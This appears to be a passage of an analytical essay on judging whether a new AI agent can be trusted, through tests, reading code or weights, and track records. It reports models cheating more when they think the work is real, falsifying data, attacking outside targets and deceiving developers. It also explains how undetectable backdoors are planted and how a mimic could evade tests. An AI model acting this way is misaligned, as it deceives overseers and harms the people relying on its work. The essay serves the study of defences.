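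Apollo also tested Astra, in six simulated environments over three days. In one research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and in none of 20,000 further runs whose prompts explained the harm that false labels would do. If Astra behaved the same whether or not it thought it was being tested, the rule of three would put its failure rate with such prompts below 0.015%. But Astra expressed awareness of being tested in its reasoning in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator of another frontier model declined to issue an assessment for this reason.

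Even if the three firms know how often a model recognises a test, they still don't know how much this changes its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) raises this objection to Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's auditors judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of test transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether awareness made those choices better or worse.

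In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating, and it cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected the older Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the result very tentative, since the experiment took a couple of days and used one environment. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task without prompting. If a single sentence can cut cheating by four-fifths, an agent that recognises a test could appear much safer than it is.

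Recognising a test can also make an agent behave worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared six OpenAI models' behaviour in a safety test and in similar real work. The test measured whether a model respects a warning that blocks its way. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Models succeeded in 61.3% of runs when they correctly guessed the test's purpose, but in only 22.8% when they guessed that it was about resisting prompt injection, presumably because they took the warning for an attacker's text and ignored it. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they matched tests to real cases only approximately.

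The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar ambiguity when it gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated network. Some of Astra's conduct closely resembled what the three firms feared most. It wrote malicious code for an open-source project outside the challenge, invented identities to deceive the developers, and made legitimate contributions first to win their trust. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the rules excluded it more clearly.

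Astra often considered that the network might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified details that showed it was. If it attacks only when it knows the target is fake, these results are a poor guide to how it would treat real projects. AISI adds that in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before taking real actions outside their task. An agent that behaves worse when it believes it is in a simulation is therefore dangerous whenever it mistakes real work for a simulation.

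### Can conduct identify a disposition?

Two theoretical papers from February 2026 ask whether better tests could ever settle the matter. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that no behavioural test can single out an agent's disposition if three assumptions hold:

1. The tester observes the agent in a finite set of situations.
2. The dispositions that the agent might have include some that respond to cues correlated with testing.
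3. Two of these dispositions produce identical conduct in every tested situation and different conduct elsewhere.

If two dispositions lead to the same conduct throughout a test, each possible test record is as likely under one as under the other. The records therefore can't favour either disposition, and more tests of the same kind don't help.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated robot that has to cross a bridge over lava. The bridge has blue guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but in real use half the layouts have none. One robot avoids lava everywhere, another steers by the guardrails and falls in without them, and a third treats missing guardrails as a sign that it can take a dangerous shortcut. All three cross safely when guardrails are present, so the test cannot distinguish the sound robot, the fragile one and the one exploiting the test.

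The third assumption contains most of the conclusion, and Santos-Grueiro says that the theorem is not a universal impossibility result. He trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply whenever a prompt openly signals an evaluation and to diverge when an equivalent prompt lacks the signal. This shows that the assumption can be met in practice, but not how common such agents are. The theorem also concerns identifying a disposition uniquely, whereas the three firms need only a high enough probability that the agent is good, which a test can provide without excluding every conceivable mimic.

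A further result in the same paper is more useful to them. Write *V* for the largest difference between tests and real work in how likely the agent is to act in any given way, and *I* for the information that its surroundings reveal about which of the two it is in. If tests and real tasks are equally common, then

*V* ≤ √(2*I*).

If the cues let the agent guess correctly 55% of the time, *I* is about 0.005 and *V* can't exceed 10 percentage points. An agent with no cues has to behave identically in tests and real work. Ten points would still be enough for a saboteur that needs to plant only one flaw in 10,000 actions, but the firms can lower the limit by removing cues. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) similarly argues that harsher tests may just move an agent's failures into conditions that distinguish real work from tests. The cues it lists include the structure of prompts,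 the tools available and whether the agent's environment keeps any trace of earlier events.

Practical testing cannot find some triggers. Srivastava shows, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a model could behave safely unless it receives an input that only someone with a secret key can construct. Without the key, a tester could search for longer than any computer can run and still see only safe behavior. The fourth firm could build such a trigger into its agent and send the input in an ordinary-looking fault report. Srivastava suggests safeguards other than external testing for this case, including monitoring the model after deployment and inspecting its internals.

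### Learning from a partner's moves

The firms will learn more about the newcomer once it starts work. Research on ad hoc teamwork, which Peter Stone and colleagues posed as a problem for the field in 2010, studies how an agent can cooperate with new partners without agreeing on anything in advance. In one common approach, the agent starts with a list of possible partner types. Each type predicts the partner's next move, and after each move the agent raises the probability of the types that predicted it well.

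Suppose the firms consider three types and start with an 80% probability that the newcomer is helpful, 15% that it is careless and 5% that it is a saboteur. A helpful agent reviews a piece of code properly 95% of the time and a careless one 70% of the time. A saboteur wants promotion, so it reviews as well as a helpful agent does. After ten proper reviews, the probabilities are:

- helpful: 93.3%
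- careless: 0.8%
- saboteur: 5.8%

After ten good reviews, the newcomer is very unlikely to be careless, but slightly more likely than before to be a saboteur. It is still exactly 16 times as likely to be helpful as to be a saboteur, because good reviews are equally likely with either type. The two types behave differently only when sabotage would benefit the saboteur, for instance on the day the newcomer first gets permission to release a version. A single observation would then be very informative, but the firms might make it too late to prevent the harm.

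This method also depends on the list of types being complete. If the firms leave out the type that works faithfully until it reads a hidden instruction, no series of moves will identify an agent of that type, and the firms will explain the agent's conduct by whichever listed type fits best.

Waiting before granting more access helps if the wait burdens a bad agent that imitates good ones more than it burdens a good agent. *Dynamic Test Design* (2026), an economic model of probation, treats this as a trade-off between the cost of keeping a bad worker on and the benefit of screening good workers without encouraging bad ones to imitate them. Some of the employer's policies in the model require her to keep testing after she would rather hire or dismiss the worker at once. Three firms short of maintainers would find it hard to keep to such a policy. A saboteur would also have little reason to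 give up during a long probation, because having an agent repair faults for a year costs only its computing time.

### Why the firms should test anyway

Many bad agents are poor at imitating good ones. A careless or easily hijacked newcomer, for example, often fails tests that a determined saboteur would pass. In the hardest problems of one hacking benchmark, OpenAI planted a tempting target outside the task. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs, even though its reasoning touched on how the trap was built, so awareness of a test doesn't guarantee a pass. Astra never attacked the target. In another test, Sol tried to get around a warning in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra. A firm choosing between these two models would have learned something from the results, but OpenAI warns that Astra's clean record covers two planted targets and is limited evidence about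 other tasks.

A test can still be informative when the agent suspects it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment from suspicion caused by the task itself. If someone asks an agent that has just joined to copy the firms' signing keys to an outside server, it may well suspect a test. It would be just as suspicious if a criminal made that request during real work, so its refusal in the test is still a fair guide to what it would do then. The result is less reliable when the suspicion comes from cues that appear only in tests, such as a customer database in which every invoice is for $100.

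Developers have several ways to remove such cues. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes testers who replay real sessions and add the test at the end, or who give a simulation the prompts and tools of a real deployment. When OpenAI had a model pick the real session from a pair containing an original and Astra's simulation, the model picked the simulation 42.6% of the time. A model that couldn't tell them apart would pick it 50% of the time. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that Beam voiced awareness of being tested no more often in most of its safety tests than in ordinary use. The exception was a set of attempts to trick Beam into breaking its rules, where some suspicion is healthy.

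More realistic tests can also remove false alarms. In a study of Gemini agents cited in the paper on realism, measured sabotage fell almost to zero once the testers made the environment more lifelike and stopped nudging the agent towards misbehaviour. The earlier tests probably caused some of the sabotage they measured.

According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that test environments convincing to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's similar concern that models may notice tests more often than researchers can detect. Anthropic considers realistic tests helpful but plans to keep using other arguments for a model's safety as well. It has already raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, from very low to low, citing incidents during hacking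 evaluations.

The three firms have an advantage over a laboratory because they can hide tests in real work. Suppose they slip ten unannounced tests into the newcomer's ordinary tasks. A mimic recognises 80% of tests and plants a flaw in anything it takes to be real. If the firms' reviewers catch those flaws, its chance of passing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If good agents pass all ten 95% of the time and the starting probability that the newcomer is good is again 95%, a newcomer that passes all ten is good with a probability of about 99.4%. The tests must differ from one another, because a mimic that recognised a giveaway shared by all ten would pass every one.

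The firms can learn more from each test by looking at how the agent worked as well as whether it succeeded. *Position* (2026) argues more generally that two agents can have the same score but differ in the property that matters, and that only their step-by-step conduct can then distinguish them. For example, two agents might both repair a date fault correctly, but one might also open the folder that holds the signing keys. Opening the folder doesn't prove bad intent, but a mimic has to avoid many more mistakes when someone reads the whole log.

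As with certificates, the firms should claim no more than a passed test supports. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) recommends this in particular for models that behave differently when tested.

A cautious mimic will not misbehave when it is only 80% sure that the work is real. It will wait for a clear sign, such as a release that it knows will reach customers. The firms can ensure that it rarely knows this by having the newcomer prepare every release in the same way, sending out only some of them, and never telling it which. The mimic must then either risk being caught in a test or keep doing useful maintenance.

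## Does access to an agent's code or weights settle the matter?

Suppose the fourth firm offers to let the other three inspect its agent's program, standing instructions and model weights. If the agent is a mimic that passes every test, those files might still contain something that makes it misbehave later. Game theorists have long studied the most favourable case, in which short programs read each other completely before they act.

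### Programs that read each other

Two programmers each decide whether to let the other use their spare disk space. Each gets 2 points if both allow it and 1 if neither does. If only one allows it, that programmer gets 0 and the other gets 3. Refusing earns a programmer 1 point more than allowing, whatever the other does, so both refuse and get 1 when they could have had 2. This is the prisoner's dilemma, with allowing as cooperation and refusing as defection.

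In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) lets each programmer submit a program that can read the other's before choosing a move. One such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both programmers submit it, both programs cooperate and each programmer gets 2. If one programmer submits anything else, the other's program defects and the one who switched gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching alone. A pair of programs with this property is called a program equilibrium. Tennenholtz proves that in any game, programs of this kind can sustain every achievable outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the other players could force on it.

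Reading an agent's program is better than hearing a promise because the program that the other side reads is the one that runs. But cooperation is fragile if an agent cooperates only with exact copies of itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that such an agent would defect against a copy with even an irrelevant change, such as an added comment. Under this rule, two honest firms whose programmers wrote different code would never cooperate.

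Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, removed this weakness with a program called FairBot. It searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. If the logic it uses proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot.

When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. Call *A* the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and *B* the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The argument that they cooperate has four steps:

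1. If *A* has a proof, the second program finds it and cooperates, so *B* is true.
2. If *B* has a proof, the first program finds it and cooperates, so *A* is true.
3. A proof of "*A* and *B*" would therefore make "*A* and *B*" true.
4. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, a system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. So "*A* and *B*" has a proof, and both programs cooperate.

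The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and even use different systems of logic, within limits, but they need enough computing power to find the proof.

Programs that decide by searching for proofs about each other do better if they require proof that the other will cooperate than if they cooperate by default. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) compares two such programs. A FairBot with a limited search cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, while a more trusting program cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. When the two meet, the trusting program cooperates and the FairBot exploits it by defecting. The paper also proves a symmetry which implies that two of the trusting programs defect against each other when their searches are long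 enough for two FairBots to cooperate.

A program that cooperates with one partner may still exploit another. Barasz and colleagues also designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against a program that always cooperates. The three firms could read PrudentBot's code, correctly conclude that it would cooperate with them, and later see it exploit a partner that always cooperates.

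Programs can also run each other instead of searching for proofs. But if each runs the other to see what it will do, the second run starts a third, and so on without end. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this by having the program cooperate outright with a small probability and otherwise copy what the other program does against it. If that probability is 5%, a chain of such programs ends after 20 on average. The last one cooperates, and the rest copy it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that this approach is relatively robust because it treats programs that behave the same way alike, even if their code differs.

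*Math for AI safety* (2026) calls the FairBot theorem a proof of concept, and practice has lagged well behind it. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, recalls a 2013 tournament in which arbitrary programs received each other's source code. Attempts to analyse opponents went so badly that the top three programs were ones that ignored the code and played at random.

### Paying to run a copy

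*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies a situation closer to the library project, in which only one side can inspect the other and each inspection costs money. Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If the assistant cooperates, it earns a profit of $50,000, which she and Bobble share equally. But Bobble may have told it to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. Alice therefore decides not to use the assistant, and both she and Bobble earn nothing.

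Bobble then shares enough of the code for Alice to hire a programmer, at a cost of $7,000, who runs the assistant in isolation and sees what it will do. The outcomes, in thousands of dollars, are:

| Alice's choice | The assistant cooperates | The assistant defects |
|---|---|---|
| Trust it without looking | Alice 25, Bobble 25 | Alice −100, Bobble 150 |
| Walk away | Both 0 | Both 0 |
| Simulate, then trust it only if it cooperates | Alice 18, Bobble 25 | Alice −7, Bobble 0 |

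If Alice always simulated, Bobble would never cheat and she could save the $7,000. If she never simulated, Bobble would always cheat. In the cooperative equilibrium, each therefore chooses at random, with odds that leave the other indifferent. Let *d* be the chance that Bobble cheats. Trusting and simulating are worth the same to Alice when

25(1 − *d*) − 100*d* = 25(1 − *d*) − 7,

which gives *d* = 7%. Let *t* be the chance that Alice trusts without looking. Bobble gets 25 by cooperating and 150*t* by cheating, so *t* = 1/6 and she simulates five times in six. Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000.

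If simulation cost only $1,000, Alice would still simulate five times in six, because that rate depends on Bobble's payoffs. Bobble would cheat 1% of the time instead of 7%. But the old equilibrium would still exist, in which Alice expects Bobble to cheat and walks away without paying for a simulation. Bobble then has no reason to become honest.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that if mistrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation that takes few enough resources creates an equilibrium that is better for both sides. When there are other obstacles, simulation can hurt. In one of their examples, two partners earn a profit and one of them locks it behind a four-letter password. There are 456,976 possible passwords, and a wrong guess leads to prison, so the money is safe. If the other partner can easily simulate the choice of password, the money is no longer safe,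 so the first partner refuses to collaborate. The fourth firm would have a similar worry about giving the three firms a copy of an agent that knows its prices and access keys.

The model assumes a perfect simulation that predicts even the agent's random choices, but a language model may choose differently the next time. Kovařík and colleagues add that the other party might supply fake code or change the code after sharing it, and that the agent must be unable to tell a simulation from reality. That is hard to guarantee for a model that can recognise tests. The firms would also need to give the copy the same inputs the real agent will get, including any message meant to trigger sabotage.

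### Language models as readers

Most programs are too complicated for a proof, but another AI model can read them and judge how they will behave. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed 12 models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time when the researchers removed comments and descriptive class names, and 84.2% when they scrambled every name in the code. Strategies that acted partly at random were harder to predict.

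Newer models would probably do better, but these strategies came from a public software library, and the people who wrote them weren't trying to fool a reader. In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other, and revised them over ten rounds after seeing the opponent's previous version. Code meant to mislead was common only among copies instructed to deceive. Those copies didn't score much better than their opponents, which is mildly encouraging, but when Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated how populations of such agents would evolve in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, either cooperative or deceptive agents could take over and remain stable.

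Glass had players publish their strategies in plain language instead of code. In each round, one player has 60 units, reads the other's strategy, and either splits the units equally or keeps them all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and worked out what the strategy of the player with the units required. The winner among nine strategies shared only with those that would share with it. It scored 59.1, compared with 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for always keeping everything. When two other models repeated the judging, each agreed with Opus on at least 96% of the decisions.

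In this game, nobody can publish a generous strategy and follow a selfish one, because the judge carries out the published strategy. Glass's results therefore suggest that conditional cooperation would do well among agents whose actual strategies were visible. The three firms first have to find out whether the newcomer will follow its published strategy.

### How accurate must the reading be?

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier described people as "translucent" to one another, meaning they can read each other's dispositions, but imperfectly. He defended constrained maximization, the disposition to keep agreements with people who will keep them too, even when cheating would bring a larger gain. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, notes that this disposition famously departs from conventional game theory. Gauthier argued that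 its benefits can outweigh the gains given up by not cheating, if others can see it well enough.

Payoffs range from 0 for being exploited to 1 for exploiting someone. The payoff is *u*″ for mutual cooperation and *u*′ for non-cooperation, with *u*″ larger than *u*′. A share *r* of the population cooperates conditionally, and the rest exploit anyone who cooperates with them. Let *p* be the chance that two conditional cooperators recognise each other and cooperate. Let *q* be the chance that a conditional cooperator who meets an exploiter misjudges it and is exploited. All other meetings end in non-cooperation.

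A conditional cooperator starts from *u*′, gains *u*″ − *u*′ when it recognises one of its own kind, and loses *u*′ when someone exploits it. On average it gets

*u*′ + *rp*(*u*″ − *u*′) − (1 − *r*)*qu*′.

An exploiter gains 1 − *u*′ whenever it fools a conditional cooperator, so it gets

*u*′ + *rq*(1 − *u*′).

The first amount is larger when *rp*(*u*″ − *u*′) exceeds *rq*(1 − *u*′) + (1 − *r*)*qu*′. Dividing by *rq*(*u*″ − *u*′) gives Gauthier's condition:

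*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*′)/(*u*″ − *u*′) + (1 − *r*)*u*′/(*r*(*u*″ − *u*′)).

The disk-space game has *u*′ = 1/3 and *u*″ = 2/3 on this scale. If half the population cooperates conditionally, the right-hand side is 2 + 1 = 3, so the chance of recognising a fellow cooperator must be more than three times the chance of being exploited. If only a tenth cooperates conditionally, the ratio must exceed 11, because there are many more potential exploiters than cooperators.

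The important figure is the share of good partners a reader recognises divided by the share of exploiters it mistakes for good partners. A cautious reader that recognises only 30% of good partners but wrongly trusts 1% of exploiters has a ratio of 30. A generous reader that recognises 95% and wrongly trusts 40% has a ratio of about 2.4, and would do better as an exploiter itself.

Suppose agents judge one another with the 88% accuracy of o4-mini, and their errors are independent and equally likely in both directions. Two cooperators recognise each other when both judge correctly, so *p* = 0.88 × 0.88, or about 0.77. An exploiter succeeds when it judges its victim correctly and the victim misjudges it, so *q* = 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.11. The ratio *p*/*q* is about 7.3, which is enough for the disk-space game when half the population cooperates.

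It is nowhere near enough for the invoice library. As before, measure payoffs in thousands of dollars and let cooperation gain 10 and being exploited lose 490. Assume too that exploiting someone gains 50. The condition becomes

*p*/*q* > 50/10 + (490/10) × (1 − *r*)/*r*.

When *r* is one half, the ratio must exceed 54, so each judgement must be right more than 98% of the time. This total includes 49, the ratio of loss to gain that set the firms' threshold for admission. The other 5 is there because Gauthier compares conditional cooperation with exploiting others, whereas the three firms only compare admitting the newcomer with refusing it.

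Gauthier's condition treats *p* and *q* as fixed, but mimics have an incentive to raise *q* by becoming harder to read. Duclaux and colleagues analyse the extreme case, in which each program has only partial information about its opponent and every player can replace its program with another that looks the same to the opponent but acts however the player likes. They prove that the stable outcomes are then exactly those of the ordinary game, in which players have no information about each other's programs, so both sides defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Gauthier's condition gives a similar answer, because it always requires the ratio of *p* to *q* to be above 1, and *p* can't be larger than *q* if exploiters look just like cooperators.

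The theorem implies that how much the fourth firm discloses matters less than whether the disclosure would differ if its agent were hostile. Showing the other firms 10,000 lines of code is useless if a saboteur would run on the same code.

### Looking inside a neural network

Reading an agent's harness can reveal which files the agent can reach, and reading its standing instructions can reveal an openly hostile order. But the agent's decisions come from the model's weights, billions of numbers set by training, which contain no readable instruction such as "plant a flaw". FairBot's method of proving how another agent will behave can't be applied here, because nobody knows how to prove a statement like "this model will never sabotage a release".

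An examiner can still learn more with an agent's weights than from conversation alone. The examiner can run copies from any point in a task, change one circumstance and compare what the agent does. The examiner can also record the network's internal activity and use a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break it down into thousands of simpler patterns, some of which a person can name.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much such access helps. They trained a language model on invented documents about quirks in the automatic scoring systems used to train AI models, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit these quirks and hide that it was doing so. Four teams that didn't know the model's objective had up to three days to investigate. The three teams with access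 to the weights and training data all found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not.

The result favours access, but it comes from four teams and one model. Three successes in three attempts can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that the method misses as many as 63% of hidden objectives. The successful teams also had the training data, which contained documents describing the quirks, so the experiment doesn't show what the weights alone would have revealed. The fourth firm could hand over its weights and say that it no longer had the data.

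*AuditBench* (2026) extended the comparison to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it did not disclose when asked. An AI agent audited the models with different sets of tools. Tools for reading the models' internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only let it question the model in varied ways. Behaviours were harder to find when the researchers had trained them into the model with examples of the behaviour rather than documents about it. Marks and colleagues had used documents, so their teams may have had an easier case than a saboteur would present.

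In both studies, a model's internals were only as informative as the methods for interpreting them, so the results disagree less than they seem to. Human teams with access to a model's weights and data beat a team without it, while an automated auditor made poor use of some tools that gave it the same kind of access. An examiner who reports finding no problems should therefore state how often the same methods have found deliberately planted behaviours.

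Some hidden behaviour may be impossible to detect by any practical method. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues proved two results about this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). A backdoor here is a change to a model that lets someone with a secret key get whatever output they want by slightly altering the input.

The first result applies to any model but assumes that the examiner can only query it. The attacker adds a component that checks each input for a valid digital signature and changes the output if it finds one. If standard cryptography is secure, nobody without the key can forge a signature, so no feasible amount of querying will reveal the change, as with Srivastava's hidden triggers. An examiner with the weights might notice the extra component.

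The second result holds even when examiners can see everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to certain simple models that begin with randomly chosen numbers. The attacker picks those numbers so that they contain a secret pattern but look random to anyone without the key. Distinguishing them from truly random numbers without the key would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. For one type of model, that problem is a variant of the "learning with errors" problem used in modern encryption.

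This second result from Goldwasser and colleagues shows that, for models in general, complete access cannot guarantee that an examiner will find a backdoor. They did not prove it for large language models, so it doesn't show that every audit of the newcomer's weights must fail. The attacker also has to control the training to plant such a backdoor. If the fourth firm uses a well-known developer's model unchanged, the three firms need to worry about the developer's training, not the fourth firm's, and can concentrate on the fourth firm's instructions and tools.

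Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, but developers report that this reasoning is incomplete evidence. Mythos 5 had suspicions of being tested that it did not write down, and Anthropic found in 2025 that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used hints, it mentioned them only about a quarter of the time.

### Who gets to look

The three firms will rarely have the chance to try any of this. Developers guard their weights because anyone who receives them can copy the model. If the fourth firm rents its model, it has no weights to show. It could show its instructions and harness, but these may reveal its prices, its customers or weaknesses that an attacker could use.

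A trusted examiner could inspect the agent on the three firms' behalf. It would work inside the developer's systems, read the fourth firm's instructions in confidence and report only its findings to the three firms. Duclaux and colleagues treat what each side can observe about the other as something a designer can choose, and an examiner would let the designer choose this precisely. For example, the examiner could load the newcomer's real instructions, run the agent through the library's release procedure 1,000 times and report how often it touched the payment code, without revealing the instructions.

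Such an examiner would have the same temptations as any certifier paid by the party it examines. The firms would also need attestation that the model the examiner inspected is the one now running, and a new examination whenever the model or its instructions change. Alice's case suggests that the examiner need not inspect every version, provided that the fourth firm can't predict which ones the examiner will choose and stands to lose enough if caught. But random inspection deters only a principal that knows its agent is hostile. If the fourth firm has unknowingly rented a model with a backdoor, the three firms depend entirely on the examiner's ability to find the backdoor.

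## How much does a good track record show?

The fourth firm may refuse to let anyone examine its agent but still offer the agent's track record as evidence. Suppose the agent has done 98 jobs for other software projects, and the customers rated all of them good. The three firms can read this record without understanding the agent's code. The jobs were also real work, so there was no test for the agent to recognise.

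### From ratings to a number

A common way to turn a record into a score is the Beta formula, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed for online markets in 2002. For an agent with *g* good jobs and *b* bad ones, the score is

(*g* + 1) / (*g* + *b* + 2).

The formula assumes that, before any ratings arrive, every success rate *s* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. An agent with success rate *s* produces the record with a probability proportional to *s*ᵍ(1 − *s*)ᵇ, and the score is the average of *s* weighted by this probability. In effect, every agent starts with one imaginary good job and one imaginary bad one. A newcomer scores 0.5, an agent with a single good job scores 0.67, and the fourth firm's agent scores 0.99.

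*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system called Cairn, where agents look up a tool, a data source or another agent before using it and rate it afterwards. Cairn uses the Beta formula but halves the weight of each rating every three days. It also reports a confidence of *n*/(*n* + 3), where *n* is the total remaining weight of the ratings, and pulls scores with low confidence towards 0.5. If all 98 good ratings had arrived today, Cairn would report a score of about 0.98. After a month without new ratings, it would report 0.50 with a confidence of 3%, which is almost what it reports for an agent that nobody has rated.

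The three firms require a 98% probability that an agent is good before they let it release new versions, and the newcomer's score of 0.99 is above that. If they treated the score as that probability, they would expect an average gain of $5,000 from admitting the newcomer (0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $490,000). But the score only estimates how often the agent succeeds at the kind of job its customers have rated. If those jobs were small repairs worth about $100 each, the whole record would cover about $9,800 of work, and a flaw planted in a release would cost the firms 50 times as much.

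If 95% of applicants are good, as in an earlier example, and saboteurs do $100 repairs as well as good agents do, a record of such repairs leaves the probability that an applicant is good at 95%. Granting release permission would then cost the firms $15,000 on average. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for controlling payments between agents, makes a related objection to automated buyers that pay any seller with a high enough score. Because the score doesn't limit the amount at risk, such a buyer can lose an arbitrarily large sum.

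### Betrayal after good work

A record can keep an agent's operator honest even if it reveals nothing about the agent's disposition, because an operator caught in a betrayal loses the business that the record brings in. Suppose the fourth firm makes a profit of $50 on each repair and its agent does ten a week. A theft of $1,000 would bring in only as much as two weeks of honest work, so it wouldn't be worth the risk. A planted flaw worth $50,000 would bring in as much as 100 weeks of repairs. The record therefore deters small betrayals by operators who mean to stay in business, but may not deter a large one, and it doesn't deter an operator who has already decided to leave. A saboteur also loses no money by building up a record, since every honest repair earns a profit.

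In 2025, a software tool called postmark-mcp showed how little effort it can take to build a good track record before exploiting it. AI agents used the tool to send email through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. The security company Koi reported that the tool worked as promised for 15 versions. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside server. The copies could include invoices and password resets. The developer used his real name and had a public profile full of legitimate projects, so a background check would probably have reassured his users.

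According to Koi, the developer copied the code of the email company Postmark's own tool and published it under the same name on npm, a public library of software packages, so he didn't have to write the harmless versions himself. Postmark describes a plan in which an impersonator built trust over 15 versions and then added the backdoor. Koi leaves open whether he was an honest developer who changed his mind, and the first 15 versions fit both accounts equally well.

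Counting versions also made the record look longer than it was. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September, so the harmless versions covered only about two days. Koi suggests that some 300 organisations were leaking 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, but this is a guess from a company that sells protection against such attacks. Users had downloaded the package more than 1,643 times before the developer, contacted by Koi, deleted it from npm. Deleting it did not remove the copies already installed.

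A single betrayal barely lowers a good rating. One disastrous release would lower the newcomer's plain score from 99/100 to 99/101, or from 0.99 to 0.98. Chard and colleagues simulated agents that answered correctly at first and then always wrongly, and Cairn detected 95% of them within the simulated period. Each wrong answer was further evidence against those agents, but a saboteur may need only one bad release.

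### New names and many names

An exposed cheat can also come back under another name. An agent with three good jobs and seven bad ones scores 4/12, or 0.33, under the Beta formula, but under a new name it scores 0.5. If names are free, every operator whose agent scores below a newcomer has a reason to rename it. Partners will then see good records and new names, but few bad records.

"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a large population whose members meet at random in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, sometimes make mistakes, and can change names at will. Much cooperation survives if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players at first, because a cheat who takes a new name has to go through it again. Honest newcomers are treated poorly too, because established players can't distinguish them from cheats with new names.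 Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation.

An operator can also use many names at once, which is called a Sybil attack. John Douceur's "The Sybil Attack" (2002) considers a network that has no central authority and tries to count its real participants by giving each one a task that uses computing power. A party with 100 times the power of the weakest honest participant can pass as 100 participants, or even more if the network doesn't test everyone at the same moment. Douceur concluded that without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

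An operator with enough names can use them to praise its own agent and slander its rivals. In Chard and colleagues' simulations, Cairn's scores stayed accurate while most raters were honest. Raters who gave every honest agent the lowest rating did almost no damage as a minority, but once they approached half of all raters, Cairn wrongly scored nearly all the honest agents as untrustworthy.

A majority can be easy to obtain. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the agents posted, voted and earned points called karma. In early 2026, *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reported that the site's 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. Anyone could have registered millions more with a simple program, because the site set no limit. Fortune (2026) quotes Wiz's Gal Nagli as saying that the site had no way to distinguish agents from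 humans using scripts. The average doesn't show how many owners made their agents vote for one another. But counting agents to measure support would have given an average owner as much influence as 88 people with one agent each.

### A public registry, measured

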